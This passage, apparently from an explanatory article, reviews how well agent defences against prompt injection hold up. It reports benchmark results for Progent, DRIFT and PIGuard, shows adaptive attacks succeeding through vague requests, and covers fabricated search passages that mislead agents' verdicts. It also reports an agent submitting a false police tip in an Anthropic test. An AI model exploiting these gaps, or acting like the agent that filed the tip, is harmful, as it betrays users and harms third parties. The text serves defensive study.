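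When a defence's rules do not fit an unfamiliar task, the agent usually fails to do the work but does not become much easier to attack. An agent using Progent completed 62.0 per cent of AgentDojo tasks but only 6.7 per cent of AgentDyn tasks, where an undefended agent completed 46.7 per cent. Failing a task is better than making a hijacked payment, but users may loosen the rules if the agent cannot do its job.

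Vague requests are a problem for both kinds of defence. Ma and colleagues divided requests into those that specify everything, those that name the action but leave details to a document, and those that leave even the action open, such as a request to do everything on a to-do list. With PIGuard and GPT-4o-mini, adaptive attacks succeeded on 17.3 per cent of fully specified requests and 54.2 per cent of requests that left the action open. When the user has asked the agent to follow whatever the list contains, an attacker's text does not need to look like an intrusion.

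Progent and DRIFT kept attack success at or below 11 per cent for all three kinds of request. But on many open requests they permit only tools that read information, so the agent cannot send, buy or change anything. In the electricity example, the guarantee works because the user's account already holds the right payee. If the agent had to take the payee from the bill, the rules would have to either allow payments to any account or block the payment.

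Limits on actions also do little against false information, because an agent can reach a wrong conclusion without using a forbidden tool. In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave agents search results that included fabricated passages and asked them to judge whether claims were true. When half the passages were false, 58.0 per cent of the verdicts GPT-4o gave were wrong, compared with 4.7 per cent without the attack. The models tested were from 2024, so current ones may do better.

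They also trapped agents in loops of fake citations, and concluded that an agent's resistance to these traps is independent of its resistance to false content, but their results are less clear. One of the five agents rarely used its tools, so it had little chance to enter a trap. Among the other four, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most resistant to both attacks and Qwen2.5-72B the least. Four agents are too few to settle whether the two kinds of resistance are independent.

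Finally, the rules themselves may be wrong. If a user pastes in a stranger's message, the system treats it as the user's own words. Narisetty and colleagues warn that the FIDES system trusts unlabeled data by default, so if someone forgets to label an attacker's text, the attacker gains the user's authority.

The false police tip shows a similar gap without an attacker. Anthropic gave Claude a list of forbidden actions that did not include submitting a form, so even code that enforced the list perfectly would have let the tip through. A list of permitted websites and actions would probably have stopped it, but the test sent the agent to randomly selected pages, so nobody could have written a complete list in advance.
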